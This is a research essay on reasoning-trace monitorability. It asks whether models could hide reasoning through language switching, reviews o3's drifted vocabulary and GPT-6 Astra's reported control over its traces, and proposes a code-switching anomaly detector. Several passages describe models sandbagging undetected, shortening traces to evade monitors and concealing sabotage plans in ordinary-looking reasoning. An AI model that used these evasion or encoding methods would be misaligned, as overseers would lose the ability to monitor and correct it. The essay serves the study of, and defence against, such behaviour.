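A model with an average surprisal of 3 bits per token has a perplexity of 8, which means it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that lowering perplexity consistently increases what models can do without writing out their reasoning. Developers work hard to lower perplexity for reasons unrelated to secrecy, so this side effect will be hard to avoid.

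A change in architecture can more directly weaken the argument for monitoring. Korbak and colleagues' argument assumes a standard transformer. A looped transformer instead sends information through some of its layers more than once before it writes anything. draganover cites reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. OpenAI says the effect on Astra's monitorability is small.

A model that can finish a task silently, within its layers, doesn't need a code because it has nothing to write down. When it can do only part of the task silently, it has fewer intermediate results to hide, so a code that carries little information becomes more useful. In the twelve-step example, a model that can do six steps silently needs to hide only one intermediate result instead of three. A few switch points may be enough for that if the result is short.

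### How well do models control what they write?

To put a message into a trace, a model also needs some control over how it writes the trace. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported a test of this control with more than 13,000 tasks. Each combined a problem from an existing benchmark with one instruction about the trace, such as to write only in lowercase, avoid certain words relevant to the problem, or add a given word to every sentence.

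The 13 models followed the instruction in only 0.1% to 15.4% of their traces. They seem to have understood what to do, because they often remarked in the trace that they were failing and then kept failing. Telling them that someone was monitoring them raised the scores slightly. OpenAI also ran an automated search for prompts that would improve control, but most of the improvement didn't carry over to new kinds of instruction.

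Larger models had somewhat more control, but longer reasoning and further training reduced it. In one small model that learned math through reinforcement learning, the score fell by more than a factor of ten during training.

The small DeepSeek model that mostly stopped using Telugu despite its instructions showed a similar lack of control. A model that can't stay in one language when asked is unlikely to be spelling out a message on request by choosing the language of each word.

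A model may be able to use a code it learned in training even if it can't use one when instructed to. Nobody told the coin-flip model to write "R" and "L", and it might have failed if someone had. Low scores on these tests are therefore more reassuring about a model that decides to hide something than about one whose training has rewarded a code. OpenAI describes the tests as a proxy. An ideal test would use models that already pursue bad goals and check whether they can control their traces to evade monitoring.

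Control also varies a lot between developers. Cheng reports that Google's Gemini models generally have more of it than OpenAI's, and that as of October 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro still had more than any current model. Cheng adds that nobody noticed the model's high control when it was released because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

OpenAI's November study found that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its reasoning trace, as can training on text that other models generated. This seems to contradict the tenfold fall reported in March, but the kind of training may explain the difference. A model trained only on math gets no reward for controlling its style, whereas training on a wider range of tasks may teach it to follow instructions everywhere, including in its trace. Text from other models could have a similar effect if it includes traces written in a prescribed style.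 Both explanations are guesses, but either way, the March results can't support a general rule that more reinforcement learning keeps traces hard to manipulate.

### What changed with GPT-6 Astra?

By September 2026, the March scores were out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares models on traces of similar length, which is fairer because longer traces are harder to control. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

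Encoding a message requires more than following an instruction such as "write in lowercase." A model can follow that instruction by doing the same thing throughout the trace, whatever it is thinking about, but a code has to change as the hidden content changes, and the model has to read it back correctly later. More control over how a model writes its reasoning therefore removes only one of the obstacles to encoded reasoning.

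Astra also became harder to monitor in more ordinary ways. In its safety overview, OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its trace. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test, Astra could do so without the monitor detecting it. Astra could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors in sabotage tasks. In most of these tests, OpenAI pushed the model to evade monitoring. Overall, the company found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

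Monitorability fell both for monitors that read only the trace and for full-context monitors, which also see the model's actions and outputs. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as reporting "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths" than for Sol.

One simple way to evade a monitor is to write less. When Astra has information that a monitor is reading its trace, it can shorten the trace disproportionately while doing something bad. This works for tasks it can do mostly without written reasoning. OpenAI therefore also tested a case where writing less wouldn't be enough, by giving Astra an extra math task to complete without alerting the monitor. Astra solved the extra problems, but a full-context monitor told to look for irrelevant math detected them every time.

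This is a sensible way to look for steganography because it doesn't require anyone to recognize the code, and a good enough code might be mathematically impossible to detect from the text alone. If a task is too long to do silently and the model completes it with no visible sign of the work, the work must be hidden somewhere. OpenAI found no such case and concluded that Astra probably can't do complex reasoning of this kind in secret.

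I find this fairly convincing for the math tasks, with two reservations. The monitor knew what sort of thing to look for, so we can't infer from its perfect record how often a general-purpose monitor would miss the same reasoning. Also, a model that can sandbag undetected could in principle hide its ability to hide things, though OpenAI had to instruct Astra to sandbag, and there is no sign that it did so here.

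OpenAI also concludes that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. This conclusion is less well supported, because a model can use its trace for a bad purpose without encoding anything. For example, a model planning to sabotage a software project could openly list which parts of the program depend on which others. A monitor that read the whole trace could still miss the plan, because the model would need the same list to do its assigned work.

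The UK AI Security Institute has seen the same general trend in its pre-release tests of models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2 December 2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

### Has any model used language choice as a code?

The experiments closest to this idea all involved a deliberate setup. Guo and colleagues prompted and trained models to reason in translated text, which they included among their ciphers. Kulumba and colleagues studied a Latin backdoor in which researchers had planted the link between the phrase and the change of language. Skaf and colleagues' models invented their own substitutes, but these were letters, symbols and nicknames, and the models invented them only because they were penalized for using the usual words.

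Researchers studying ordinary mixed-language traces haven't found a code either, though they were mostly investigating other questions. Li and colleagues tested individual switches, but their tests couldn't distinguish a code from the ordinary effect of a change in wording. Lin and Jurgens sorted switches by their apparent purpose, which doesn't rule out a hidden one. A model could quote a phrase in Arabic for a good reason and still use the choice between Arabic and English to record a result.

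So the lack of evidence partly reflects a lack of searching. Still, the experiments suggest what a monitor might encounter first. When a penalty blocked the usual way to write multiplication, the model used substitutes with the same meaning. If a developer penalized certain English words and checked only for those words, the model might similarly use Chinese translations. The trace would then contain an ordinary switch, like QwQ's 相似, and anyone who read Chinese could understand it.

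## Can a reasoning trace be strange without hiding anything?

A reasoning trace can be very strange without hiding anything. Training can lead a model to use ordinary words in unusual senses or to pick up verbal habits that serve no function, and either may puzzle a monitor as much as a code would. Anyone looking for covert signals in mixed-language text therefore has to consider this kind of language drift as well as natural switching. So far, drift explains the strangest known traces better than hidden messages do.

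### Odd words in OpenAI's traces

The best-known examples come from o3, a successor to OpenAI's o1. In joint tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies scheming in AI models, o3 wrote fragments such as "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) reports that "marinade" was 8,344 times as common in o3's traces on science puzzles as in normal human text. After one long loop of "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim", the model wrote "Ok I'm going insane" and went back to the task.

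Bronson Schoen of Apollo, who has read an unusual number of raw traces, discussed these words in an interview for Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug* in August 2026. Early in training, the model used them about as often as people did on the web in 2017, but its use of them rose sharply as it trained on capabilities. Schoen informally estimates that they make sense about a third of the time. "Illusions" sometimes has roughly its English meaning, as in "illusions of passing a test", but sometimes the model writes only "disclaim illusions". Schoen's team hoped to work out what each word meant, but the meanings depended too much on context. His best guess is that the words are much closer to noise than to complex steganography, although the model seems to get some use out of them.

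Other words look normal but change meaning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, tracked "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" through part of o3's reinforcement learning. The model rarely used these words at first, but later used them more often, and increasingly to refer to whoever might be grading or overseeing it rather than to anything in the task. It also used "Redwood", as in the AI safety organization Redwood Research, for nearly anything to do with safety or evaluation.

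Finding these changes took extensive manual review, whereas a reader can hardly miss "disclaim disclaim illusions". So Davies and Bearman's view that drift is apparent on inspection holds for the gibberish but not for "watchers". A structural test wouldn't detect "watchers" either, because the word is in a normal place in a normal sentence.

The gibberish and the changes of meaning may also have different causes. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* reports that repetition like "disclaim disclaim illusions" was less frequent before o3's alignment training than in the final model. So reinforcement learning on capabilities may have made the odd words common, and a later stage may have made the model repeat them.

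Odd words make a trace harder to judge even when the model hides nothing. The main takeaway from the LessWrong discussion of the metagaming post was that a trace often fits many mutually exclusive explanations of the model's actions. The evaluation group METR faced this difficulty in November 2025 when it checked 81 transcripts from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming. In one transcript, the model wrote that some programs might be invalid because of "code illusions". METR found no indication of deliberate underperformance, but the sample was too small for a confident conclusion.

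### Gibberish in other models

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, studied unreadable passages in otherwise valid traces. Removing those passages considerably reduced performance, and Sullivan and Koller (2026) conclude in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that text that looks like nonsense to people can still be useful to the model.

Jose suggested a more modest interpretation in a comment on 1a3orn's post shortly before the paper came out. The odd tokens might not be part of the reasoning themselves, but might give the network extra passes through its layers in which to reason. Jose expected that removing them would do a little harm. Even that harm would be hard to interpret, because removing tokens a model would normally write makes it continue from unfamiliar text. Li and colleagues had a similar problem when they blocked QwQ's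 English tokens.

Some gibberish may not come from training at all. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* quotes a chemistry trace in which "the number of possible organic products is PHÂN Laoboot". "Phân" is a Vietnamese word unrelated to the rest of the sentence, so a structural test would rightly flag the switch. The post raises the suspicion that companies hosting DeepSeek's R1 had set it up badly. Jose replied that, as far as he remembered, the hosts with readable traces were those running quantized copies, which store the model's numbers less precisely. If the suspicion is right, a monitor could mistake gibberish caused by a faulty setup for a code.

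### What Sullivan and Koller proved

Sullivan and Koller wanted to know whether RLVR alone could produce drift. They define drift as the expected Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between human language and the model:

LD(π) = E over prompts x of D_KL( P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) )

Here P is an ideal description of human language and π is the model. For each prompt x, both assign a probability to every possible pair of trace and answer. The divergence is the extra surprisal of human writing under the model, compared with under P. It is zero if the model writes exactly as people do.

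Suppose people solve a problem only in plain English. If the model writes the way they do in half its attempts and produces gibberish in the other half, its drift is 1 bit. If it writes the way they do in only one of every 1,024 attempts, its drift is 10 bits. Each further halving of that fraction adds another bit, so drift has no maximum.

The first theorem is that RLVR sets no limit on drift. The reward depends only on the answer, so models that give the same answers earn the same reward even if their traces differ. Sullivan and Koller imagine a model that always writes the trace people would be least likely to write, then gives the best answer. They blend it into the original model in steadily larger proportions. The reward never falls, but human-like traces become less and less probable, so drift grows without limit.

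Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate a fixed set of examples, does limit how far the model's traces can drift from human language. The examples include traces as well as answers, so a model that almost never wrote such traces would do worse at its training task. The examples are themselves a fixed distance from human language, and Sullivan and Koller prove that the model's drift must stay below some finite bound. That bound could still be large, so fine-tuning on o3's traces could teach another model to write "disclaim disclaim illusions" without contradicting the theorem.

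The last theorem concerns the cost of preventing drift. For any limit on drift, there is a looser limit that allows a higher reward:

for every ε there is a δ > ε such that (best reward with drift ≤ δ) > (best reward with drift ≤ ε)

The proof relies on people sometimes giving wrong answers, while the model with the highest possible reward always gives the answer most likely to be correct. That model gives zero probability to some things people write, so its drift is infinite. Any model within a drift limit can therefore improve its reward by moving slightly towards that model, but the best model within the limit would exceed it by doing so.

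### What the proofs leave open

Sullivan and Koller take the last theorem to suggest that developers can't keep traces easy to monitor without giving up performance. The theorem doesn't establish this, because under their definition a model can have high drift while its traces remain perfectly readable. Suppose people solve a problem in plain English and get it right 90% of the time. A model that writes the same plain English but makes a mistake once in a million attempts has a drift of about 1.5 bits. At one mistake in a billion, its drift is about 2.5 bits, and if it never makes a mistake, its drift is infinite.

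They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't require any change in the traces, but argue that a change in the answers alone still counts as language drift. On a problem that most people get wrong, a typical human trace leads to a wrong answer. If a model writes that trace and then gives the correct answer, the words can no longer mean what they appear to mean. But another model could write the rarer human traces that solve the problem correctly. DeepSeek reported a slight loss of accuracy when it rewarded R1 for staying in one language. This is better evidence than the theorem that keeping traces in ordinary human language reduces accuracy, although it covers only one kind of reward.

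The other two theorems concern how much drift is possible, not how much actually occurs. The steadily stranger models in the first proof are a mathematical construction, and nobody has shown that a training algorithm would produce them. Sullivan and Koller say that RLVR allows drift but doesn't cause it, and that a particular supervised run could drift further than an RLVR run on the same task. They also cite earlier work suggesting that reinforcement learning favors solutions close to the starting model.

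They hypothesize that drift comes from novel tasks. If a model can already solve a problem some of the time, training only has to make its successful approaches more common. If it can't, it has to find new behavior, which may include new ways of using words.

### Do separate training runs drift apart?

To test the hypothesis, Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, running RLVR five times and supervised fine-tuning five times on each model. They couldn't measure drift directly, because nobody has a complete description of human language, so they measured how easily other models could follow the traces. They cut each trace off at ten points and had three other small models guess the answer from the partial trace, without seeing the question. They then repeated the test with sibling models, which came from the other four runs with the same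 starting model and training method.

The last two columns compare RLVR with supervised fine-tuning at similar accuracy. A negative number means that the RLVR traces were harder to follow.

| Starting model | Accuracy before training | After RLVR | After supervised fine-tuning | Legibility to other models | Legibility to siblings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.28 | −0.15 |
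| Gemma 3 1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | 0.01 | 0.39 |

Qwen could already solve most of the problems before RLVR, and much of what it learned was to stop after giving an answer. Its traces stayed as legible as those from supervised training. Llama and Gemma had more to learn, and their RLVR traces became harder to follow. This fits the hypothesis, but Qwen is the only model that started with high accuracy, and it also differs from the others in other ways.

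Llama and Gemma's RLVR siblings also had more trouble following one another than the supervised siblings did. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run drifted in its own direction, so even a model with the same starting point and training data may be a poor monitor. The supervised siblings all imitated the same examples, which explains part of the difference. Still, if the result holds for larger models, a baseline for natural switching would have to come from the same run that the monitor is checking.

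The changes in these small models were mild. In one problem, dog grooming is priced at $100 with a 30% discount, and the task is to find what John pays. The RLVR model writes that "the total cost of the dog is $100", subtracts the discount, and gives the cost of the grooming as $70. The trace mislabels the price of the grooming as the cost of the dog, but a person can easily follow it.

Sullivan and Koller also checked that the models were using their traces. When they replaced a trace with one from a different problem, the model became much less likely to give its original answer. So a drifted trace can affect the answer without hiding anything, and showing that a strange passage has such an effect isn't enough to show that it contains a hidden message.

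### Is language mixing a kind of drift?

Sullivan and Koller cite DeepSeek's language mixing as an example of hard-to-read reasoning, but add in a footnote that it may not be genuine drift, because bilingual people switch languages too. By their definition, whether it counts as drift depends on whose language P describes. The phrase "the ratio of 相似 triangles" is foreign to P if P covers only people who write in English, but it might be ordinary if P includes Chinese-English bilinguals.

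Their measure would be a poor detector of odd switches in any case. A model that writes exactly as people do half the time has at most 1 bit of drift, whatever it writes the other half. The measure rises when the model stops producing some kinds of human writing, but it barely changes when the model occasionally adds something strange, which is what a monitor would be looking for.

Mixing and drift can also appear together. Apollo found that 0.55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words were often sensible substitutes within English sentences, like QwQ's 相似, but they were more frequent when the reasoning had degenerated into repetitive loops. A sensible Chinese word in a loop could be natural switching, drift or both.

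### Why would a model write odd text?

1a3orn lists six possible causes, which could operate together or at different points in training:

| Explanation | How the odd text arises | What we should then see |
|---|---|---|
| Useful shorthand | New terms help the model reason | Removing them does great harm, and their frequencies follow the pattern common to human languages |
| Leftover habit | Useless words happened to accompany successful reasoning, so training rewarded both | Removing them does little or no harm |
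| Fresh start | Filler gets the model out of a rut | The filler comes in long chunks, and removing it does some harm |
| Random drift | Nothing holds the wording in place | Penalizing odd language costs no performance |
| Conflicting habits | Two learned routines interfere with each other | Odd text appears on unusual questions and doesn't increase greatly during training |
| Deliberate hiding | The model conceals its reasoning from people | Odd text is more common when people are likely to be checking |

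The evidence counts most clearly against deliberate hiding. "Marinade" appeared at 6,943 times its normal frequency on alignment puzzles, where o3 might expect someone to check its reasoning, and at 8,344 times on science puzzles. Schoen also found the odd words more common on hard science questions than on alignment tasks. But this doesn't rule out encoded reasoning, because a code that helped a model calculate would be most useful on hard problems, whether or not anyone was checking.

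Conflicting habits can't be the main cause either, since the words became much more common during training. Random drift alone doesn't easily explain why DeepSeek's language reward lowered accuracy.

Leftover habits could explain the most repetitive passages, since GRPO can spread a useless word the same way it can spread language mixing. In one trace, o3 wrote "overshadow parted illusions" and then a clear sentence about how a typical model would perform. That sentence means the same without the three words. Filler may also help a model "clear its mind" and start fresh, which fits the trace in which o3 went back to the task after its loop.

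The best explanation for "watchers" is that it is useful shorthand, one word for several kinds of overseer. But text that looks like shorthand doesn't always save tokens. In a 2026 debate on LessWrong, one participant examined DeepSeek V3.2, which DeepSeek had trained with a penalty for long traces. In puzzles about animals, V3.2 shortened "Dog" to "Dg", which takes two tokens instead of one. One abbreviated passage took 92 tokens, three more than the same passage with the names written out. This looks more like an imitation of human notes than an efficient new language.

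In an example of language mixing from the same debate, a model wrote 也不知到 in the middle of its reasoning, a mistake for 也不知道 ("also don't know"). The last characters of the two phrases sound alike, so people who type Chinese phonetically can easily choose the wrong one. A model doesn't type, so it probably picked up the mistake from people's writing, though a monitor might suspect that the misspelled phrase was part of a code.

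1a3orn also doubts that a model would develop a code in which describing a plan as "firm", "robust" or "sound" carries a hidden meaning. These words already differ in meaning, so a model would more naturally use those differences than invent new ones. This argument is weaker for a choice between languages, because "similar" and 相似 mean the same thing in a geometry problem.

Participants also disagreed about whether drift is the normal result of RLVR. Some considered o3 an outlier, because traces from DeepSeek, Qwen and other model families are much closer to ordinary English, even when the models are more capable. Others replied that changes in what words mean, as with "watchers", matter more than gibberish, and that other developers may have trained their models to write readable traces. Developers disclose too little about their training to settle this.

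Schoen finds a clean trace more worrying than a messy one, because messy wording suggests the model was under little pressure to make its reasoning look good, and such pressure may be what produced the clean trace. He admits that the correlation is imperfect, and a readable trace could also come from a model that never drifted.

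## How could theories of switching be turned into a test for anomalies?

No published detector appears to use theories of code-switching to look for covert signals in reasoning traces. The nearest work, *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, examines a trace's effects rather than its grammar. It measures a "steganographic gap", which in its experiments varied with how strongly the reasoning was encoded and how capable the monitor was.

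Linguists and engineers have built most of the parts for a structural test, usually for other purposes such as speech recognition. The test would label the language of each word, find each clause's matrix language, and mark switches that break a grammatical constraint. It would then score how expected the other switches are, adjust for the kind of problem, and combine the results into one number. Nobody has run such a test on real traces, so its error rates are unknown.

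A good test should pass "the ratio of 相似 triangles", which QwQ wrote and a bilingual reader can easily follow. It should flag the invented variant "the ratio 的 similar triangles", which fits neither English nor Chinese grammar.

### Labeling each word

Every later step depends on the language labels, which can be very unreliable. Srivastava and Singh (2021), in *Challenges and Limitations with the Metrics Measuring the Complexity of Code-Mixed Text*, ran five labeling programs on a Hindi-English sentence written in Latin letters. One program labeled "bus" as Latin, "office" as Japanese and "point" as German. Human annotators had also made mistakes in existing datasets, such as labeling the English words "post" and "innings" as Hindi.

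Lin and Jurgens had a much better labeler, but switches in traces are so rare that even its 93.3% accuracy isn't enough. QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages once every 217 tokens on Chinese problems, or about five times per 1,000. With two false switch points for each of its 67 or so mistakes, the labeler could add as many as 134 per 1,000 words. Only about one in thirty of the reported switches would then be real. To keep the false switch points below the real ones, the labeler could make only about two such mistakes per 1,000 words, which means an accuracy of 99.8%. (Words and tokens aren't the same unit, but the difference is too small to change the conclusion.)

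Lin and Jurgens's figure covers many languages, several of which share the Latin alphabet. Chinese and English should be much easier to separate, because a program can tell them apart by their scripts. Gambäck and Das note in *Comparing the Level of Code-Switching in Corpora* that Mandarin and English were the easiest pair to separate in a 2014 labeling competition for this reason.

Script alone isn't always enough to identify a switch, though. A program still has to classify "Cauchy" in a Chinese sentence as an English word or just a name, and "max" as a word or part of a formula. In a trace with five real switches per 1,000 tokens, wrongly counting a few of these as switches could double the measured rate.

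### Measuring the mixture

Once the words have labels, a few standard formulas describe how a text mixes languages. The code-mixing index measures how much of the text is outside its main language:

code-mixing index = 100 × (1 − max(wᵢ) / (n − u))

Here n is the number of words, u is the number that belong to no language, such as symbols, and max(wᵢ) is the number in the most common language. A text in one language scores 0, and an even mixture of two languages scores 50.

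The integration index measures how often the language changes. With N labeled words there are N − 1 places where it could change:

integration index = number of switch points / (N − 1)

Burstiness measures whether the switches come in clusters. It uses the lengths of the spans, which are unbroken runs of words in one language:

burstiness = (σ − μ) / (σ + μ)

Here μ is the mean span length and σ is the standard deviation. Perfectly regular switching scores −1, random switching in a long text scores about 0, and extreme clustering approaches 1. *Burstiness and Memory in Complex Systems* (Goh and Barabási, 2008) introduced the idea as a way to compare things like emails, earthquakes and heartbeats. *Metrics for Modeling Code-Switching Across Corpora* (Guzmán, Ricard and colleagues, 2017) applied measures of this kind to mixed-language text.

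The full QwQ sentence about similar triangles has 28 words, but six of them are labels for points and lines, such as "AB". The other 22 consist of 21 English words and one Chinese word, so the code-mixing index is 100 × (1 − 21/22), or 4.5. There are two switch points, one on each side of 相似, which gives an integration index of 2/21, or 0.095. The spans are 20, 1 and 1 words long, with a mean of 7.33 and a standard deviation of 8.96, so burstiness is 1.63/16.29, or 0.10.

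For comparison, *Simple Tools for Exploring Variation in Code-Switching for Linguists* (Guzman, Serigos and colleagues, 2016) analyzes a sentence from *Killer Crónicas*, a bilingual memoir by Susana Chávez-Silverman: "Anyway, al taxista right away le noté un acentito, not too specific". It means roughly "Anyway, I noticed right away that the taxi driver had a slight accent, not too specific."

| | QwQ's sentence | The same sentence with 的 | *Killer Crónicas* |
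|---|---|---|---|
| Span lengths | 20, 1, 1 | 19, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 2, 4, 3 |
| Code-mixing index | 4.5 | 4.5 | 50 |
| Integration index | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.36 |
| Burstiness | 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.40 |

The ungrammatical variant has the same code-mixing and integration indexes as QwQ's real sentence. Srivastava and Singh found the same weakness with the Hindi-English sentence "FATHER ab hospital mein hi rahenge" ("Father will stay in the hospital now"). Swapping "father" and "hospital" made the sentence nonsensical but changed none of the scores. These formulas use only the sequence of language labels. *From Human Judgements to Predictive Models* (2024) describes an alternative called SyMCoM, which also records the parts of speech that each language contributes.

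A test also needs more than one measure of switching. In *AfriSwitch* (2026), a collection of mixed-language African speech, Akan recordings had the highest code-mixing index (28.2) but only 2.9 switches per utterance. Swahili recordings had a slightly lower index (25.7) but 10.3 switches per utterance. Akan speakers switched less often but used the two languages almost equally, while Swahili speakers often inserted short stretches of the other language.

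Burstiness is particularly hard to use on traces because they contain so few switches. A text with three spans can't score above 0.17, so QwQ's 0.10 is actually close to the maximum. Even a trace with seven switches, the average for QwQ-32B-Preview on Chinese problems, can't score above 0.45. Kim and Jo (2016), in *Measuring burstiness for finite event sequences*, propose a correction, in which r is σ/μ and n is the number of intervals:

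corrected burstiness = (√(n+1) · r − √(n−1)) / ((√(n+1) − 2) · r + √(n−1))

This raises QwQ's score from 0.10 to 0.73. The formula treats the sequence as a loop, so it is only approximate for text, which has a beginning and an end. It also removes the ceiling but doesn't make three spans more informative. QwQ's sentence scores high only because it has one foreign word near the end.

### Finding the matrix language

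*Methods for Automatic Matrix Language Determination of Code-Switched Speech* (Iakovenko and Hain, 2024) turns Myers-Scotton's principles into three programs. The first looks for single words surrounded by the other language and takes the surrounding language as the matrix language. The second translates the utterance word by word into each language, keeping the original order, and checks which version is more probable under a language model. For example, "你觉得我们speak clear enough 吗" ("Do you think we speak clearly enough?") ends with a Chinese question particle, and no English sentence ends with a word like that. The third checks whether only one of the languages supplies function words, such as "the" or "and".

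They applied the programs to Mandarin-English speech from Southeast Asia and Spanish-English speech from Miami. For 91 of the Miami utterances, they could compare the results with labels assigned by people:

| Method | Mandarin–English utterances covered | Spanish–English utterances covered | F1 score on hand-labeled utterances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 36% | 60% | 100% |
| Word order | 100% | 100% | 67% |
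| Function words | 31% | 58% | 93% |

An F1 score accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and 100% is perfect. The high scores cover only the utterances that a method can judge. When Iakovenko and Hain included the others, the single-word method fell to 55% and the function-word method to 48%, both below the score for word order.

Misidentifying the matrix language can make an ordinary sentence look like a violation. One speaker said "but 我的parents 都没有sponsor 我" ("but my parents didn't sponsor me"). The single-word and word-order methods both identified Chinese as the matrix language. The function-word method identified English, presumably because "but" was the only function word it detected. A test that used English as the matrix language would then flag the sentence's Chinese grammar as a violation.

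Spanish and English cause similar disagreements. *Predicting the presence of a Matrix Language in code-switching* (Bullock, Guzmán and colleagues, 2018) compared three definitions of the matrix language: the language with the most words, the most verbs or the most function words. The definitions agreed on only 58% of 7,879 mixed sentences. In the sentence about the taxi driver, the word count is tied at six each, but Spanish has the only verb and three of the five function words.

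Most mixed traces should be easier than this. Bullock and colleagues found that the definitions agreed more often when one language clearly dominated, and that counting words was a good first approximation in those cases. QwQ-32B-Preview fits, since only 4.3% of its tokens on Chinese problems were in another language. All three definitions would give English for the sentence about similar triangles.

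Deuchar's most useful clue, a verb that agrees with its subject, doesn't work when the frame is Chinese because Chinese verbs don't change to match their subjects. But word order differs more between Chinese and English than between Spanish and English. Iakovenko and Hain suggest that this makes word order a better guide for Chinese and English.

### Marking switches that break a rule

QwQ's phrase passes Myers-Scotton's principles with English as the matrix language, because 相似 is a content word and appears where English puts adjectives. The invented variant should fail because 的 is a grammatical word from the embedded language. But Iakovenko and Hain count only determiners, auxiliaries and conjunctions as function words. A program that classed 的 as a particle would treat it like a noun and accept the variant, so anyone adapting this method to traces would have to extend the list.

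In *Matrix Language Identification for Code-Switching*, Iakovenko (2025) developed ways to discover the relevant grammatical words from data. The thesis also used the matrix-language methods to judge how natural simulated mixed-language text is, using ratings from native speakers in four language pairs. The constraint step requires a similar judgment, although a reasoning trace differs from text made to imitate bilingual speech.

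Poplack's equivalence constraint gives a different answer for QwQ's phrase. The strict 1981 version forbids a switch anywhere inside the phrase because Chinese and English order it differently, so both the real sentence and the invented one would fail. Treating 相似 as a nonce borrowing would let the real sentence pass, but a program would need a rule for when to do so.

A violation should therefore count as one piece of evidence, not as proof. If QwQ breaks the equivalence constraint in a third of its ordinary switches, another violation is very weak evidence of an anomaly. The matrix-language principles seem a better starting point for single inserted words, which are common in QwQ's traces.

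The software can create false violations as well. To compare word order in two languages, Sterner and Teufel had to translate each mixed sentence into both, match up the words, and analyze the grammar. They checked 100 German-English examples by hand and found that only 84 were mixed sentences with a clear meaning. The tools handled 70% of those 84 without error. Translation caused the most errors. German and English are among the languages these tools handle best.

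Grammar software may also mislabel words at the switch points a test would need to check. *Parsing the Switch* (2025) found frequent Spanish-English switches at the main verb, where earlier research had found strong constraints. It suggests that some of these may be errors in which the software labeled auxiliary verbs as main verbs. A detector with the same fault would flag ordinary sentences as breaking the rules.

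### Scoring the other switches

A switch can follow the rules and still be unusual. Sterner and Teufel's sentence pairs offer a way to measure this. In one of their examples, a speaker says "同学们会大概知道 what they want to do in the future" ("The students will probably know what they want to do in the future"). The altered version also puts "know" in English, which moves the switch one word earlier. A language model can then compare the two:

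naturalness score = log₂ P(original sentence) − log₂ P(altered sentence)

The original scores 2 bits if it is four times as probable as the altered version, and −2 bits if it is a quarter as probable. A negative score means the original switch is in the less expected place. Because both versions contain a switch, this largely avoids the problem Calvillo and colleagues faced, where the change of language itself makes the next word surprising.

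The language model that estimates the probability of each switch should be a different model from the one under suspicion. A model that had learned to switch languages as a code would assign a high probability to its own coded switches, so they would look normal.

Using two different scorers might help, because the largest Llama model and the grammar-only network often disagreed about German-English pairs, and both were wrong on only 4.4% of them. Sterner and Teufel suggest combining grammatical information with a language model's knowledge of words. But the network relies heavily on correct language labels. Randomizing those labels reduced its accuracy from 79.4% to 56.8%, not far above guessing, while randomizing the parts of speech reduced it only to 77.7%. Poor labels would therefore make this step less accurate, as well as the switch count.

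### Adjusting for the problem

The same number of switches can be ordinary in one trace and very unusual in another. On English problems, QwQ-32B-Preview switched only once every 150,000 tokens. A simple estimate of the normal number is:

expected switches = number of tokens × switch rate for similar problems

For a 2,000-token trace, this gives about nine switches on a Chinese problem and about 0.01 on an English one. Two switches would therefore be unremarkable on a Chinese problem but highly unusual on an English one. Even so, Li and colleagues found a switch on 0.6% of the English problems they tested, so a test that flagged every trace with a switch would raise 60 alarms per 10,000 English traces.

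"Similar problems" should also mean problems of similar difficulty and topic, since both affect mixing. Lin and Jurgens also adjusted for differences between models, languages and questions when they studied whether switching predicts correct answers. In the 7,000 traces where they first measured switching, bursty switching was associated with wrong answers. An unadjusted test might therefore flag a model just because the problems were hard for it.

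However, adjusting for difficulty could hide a code that helps a model reason. The model would probably use such a code most on hard problems, so if the reference traces already included it, the adjustment would treat the extra switches as a normal effect of difficulty.

### Choosing what to compare with

The reference traces or texts could come from people, from other models, or from earlier versions of the same model. These sources have very different switch rates:

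| Text | Switches per 1,000 words or tokens |
|---|---|
| Mixed dialogues in English and Chinese, Malay or Tamil | 360–400 |
| *Killer Crónicas* | 197 |
| *Yo-Yo Boing!*, a bilingual novel by Giannina Braschi | 34 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, Chinese problems | 4.6 |
| QwQ-32B, Chinese problems | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Chinese problems | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Chinese problems | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, Chinese problems | 0.14 |

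The dialogue figures come from *CS-Sum* (2025), and the figures for the two books come from Guzman and colleagues. Both books contain almost equal amounts of Spanish and English, but one switches between them about six times as often as the other, *Yo-Yo Boing!*, which has more long passages in a single language.

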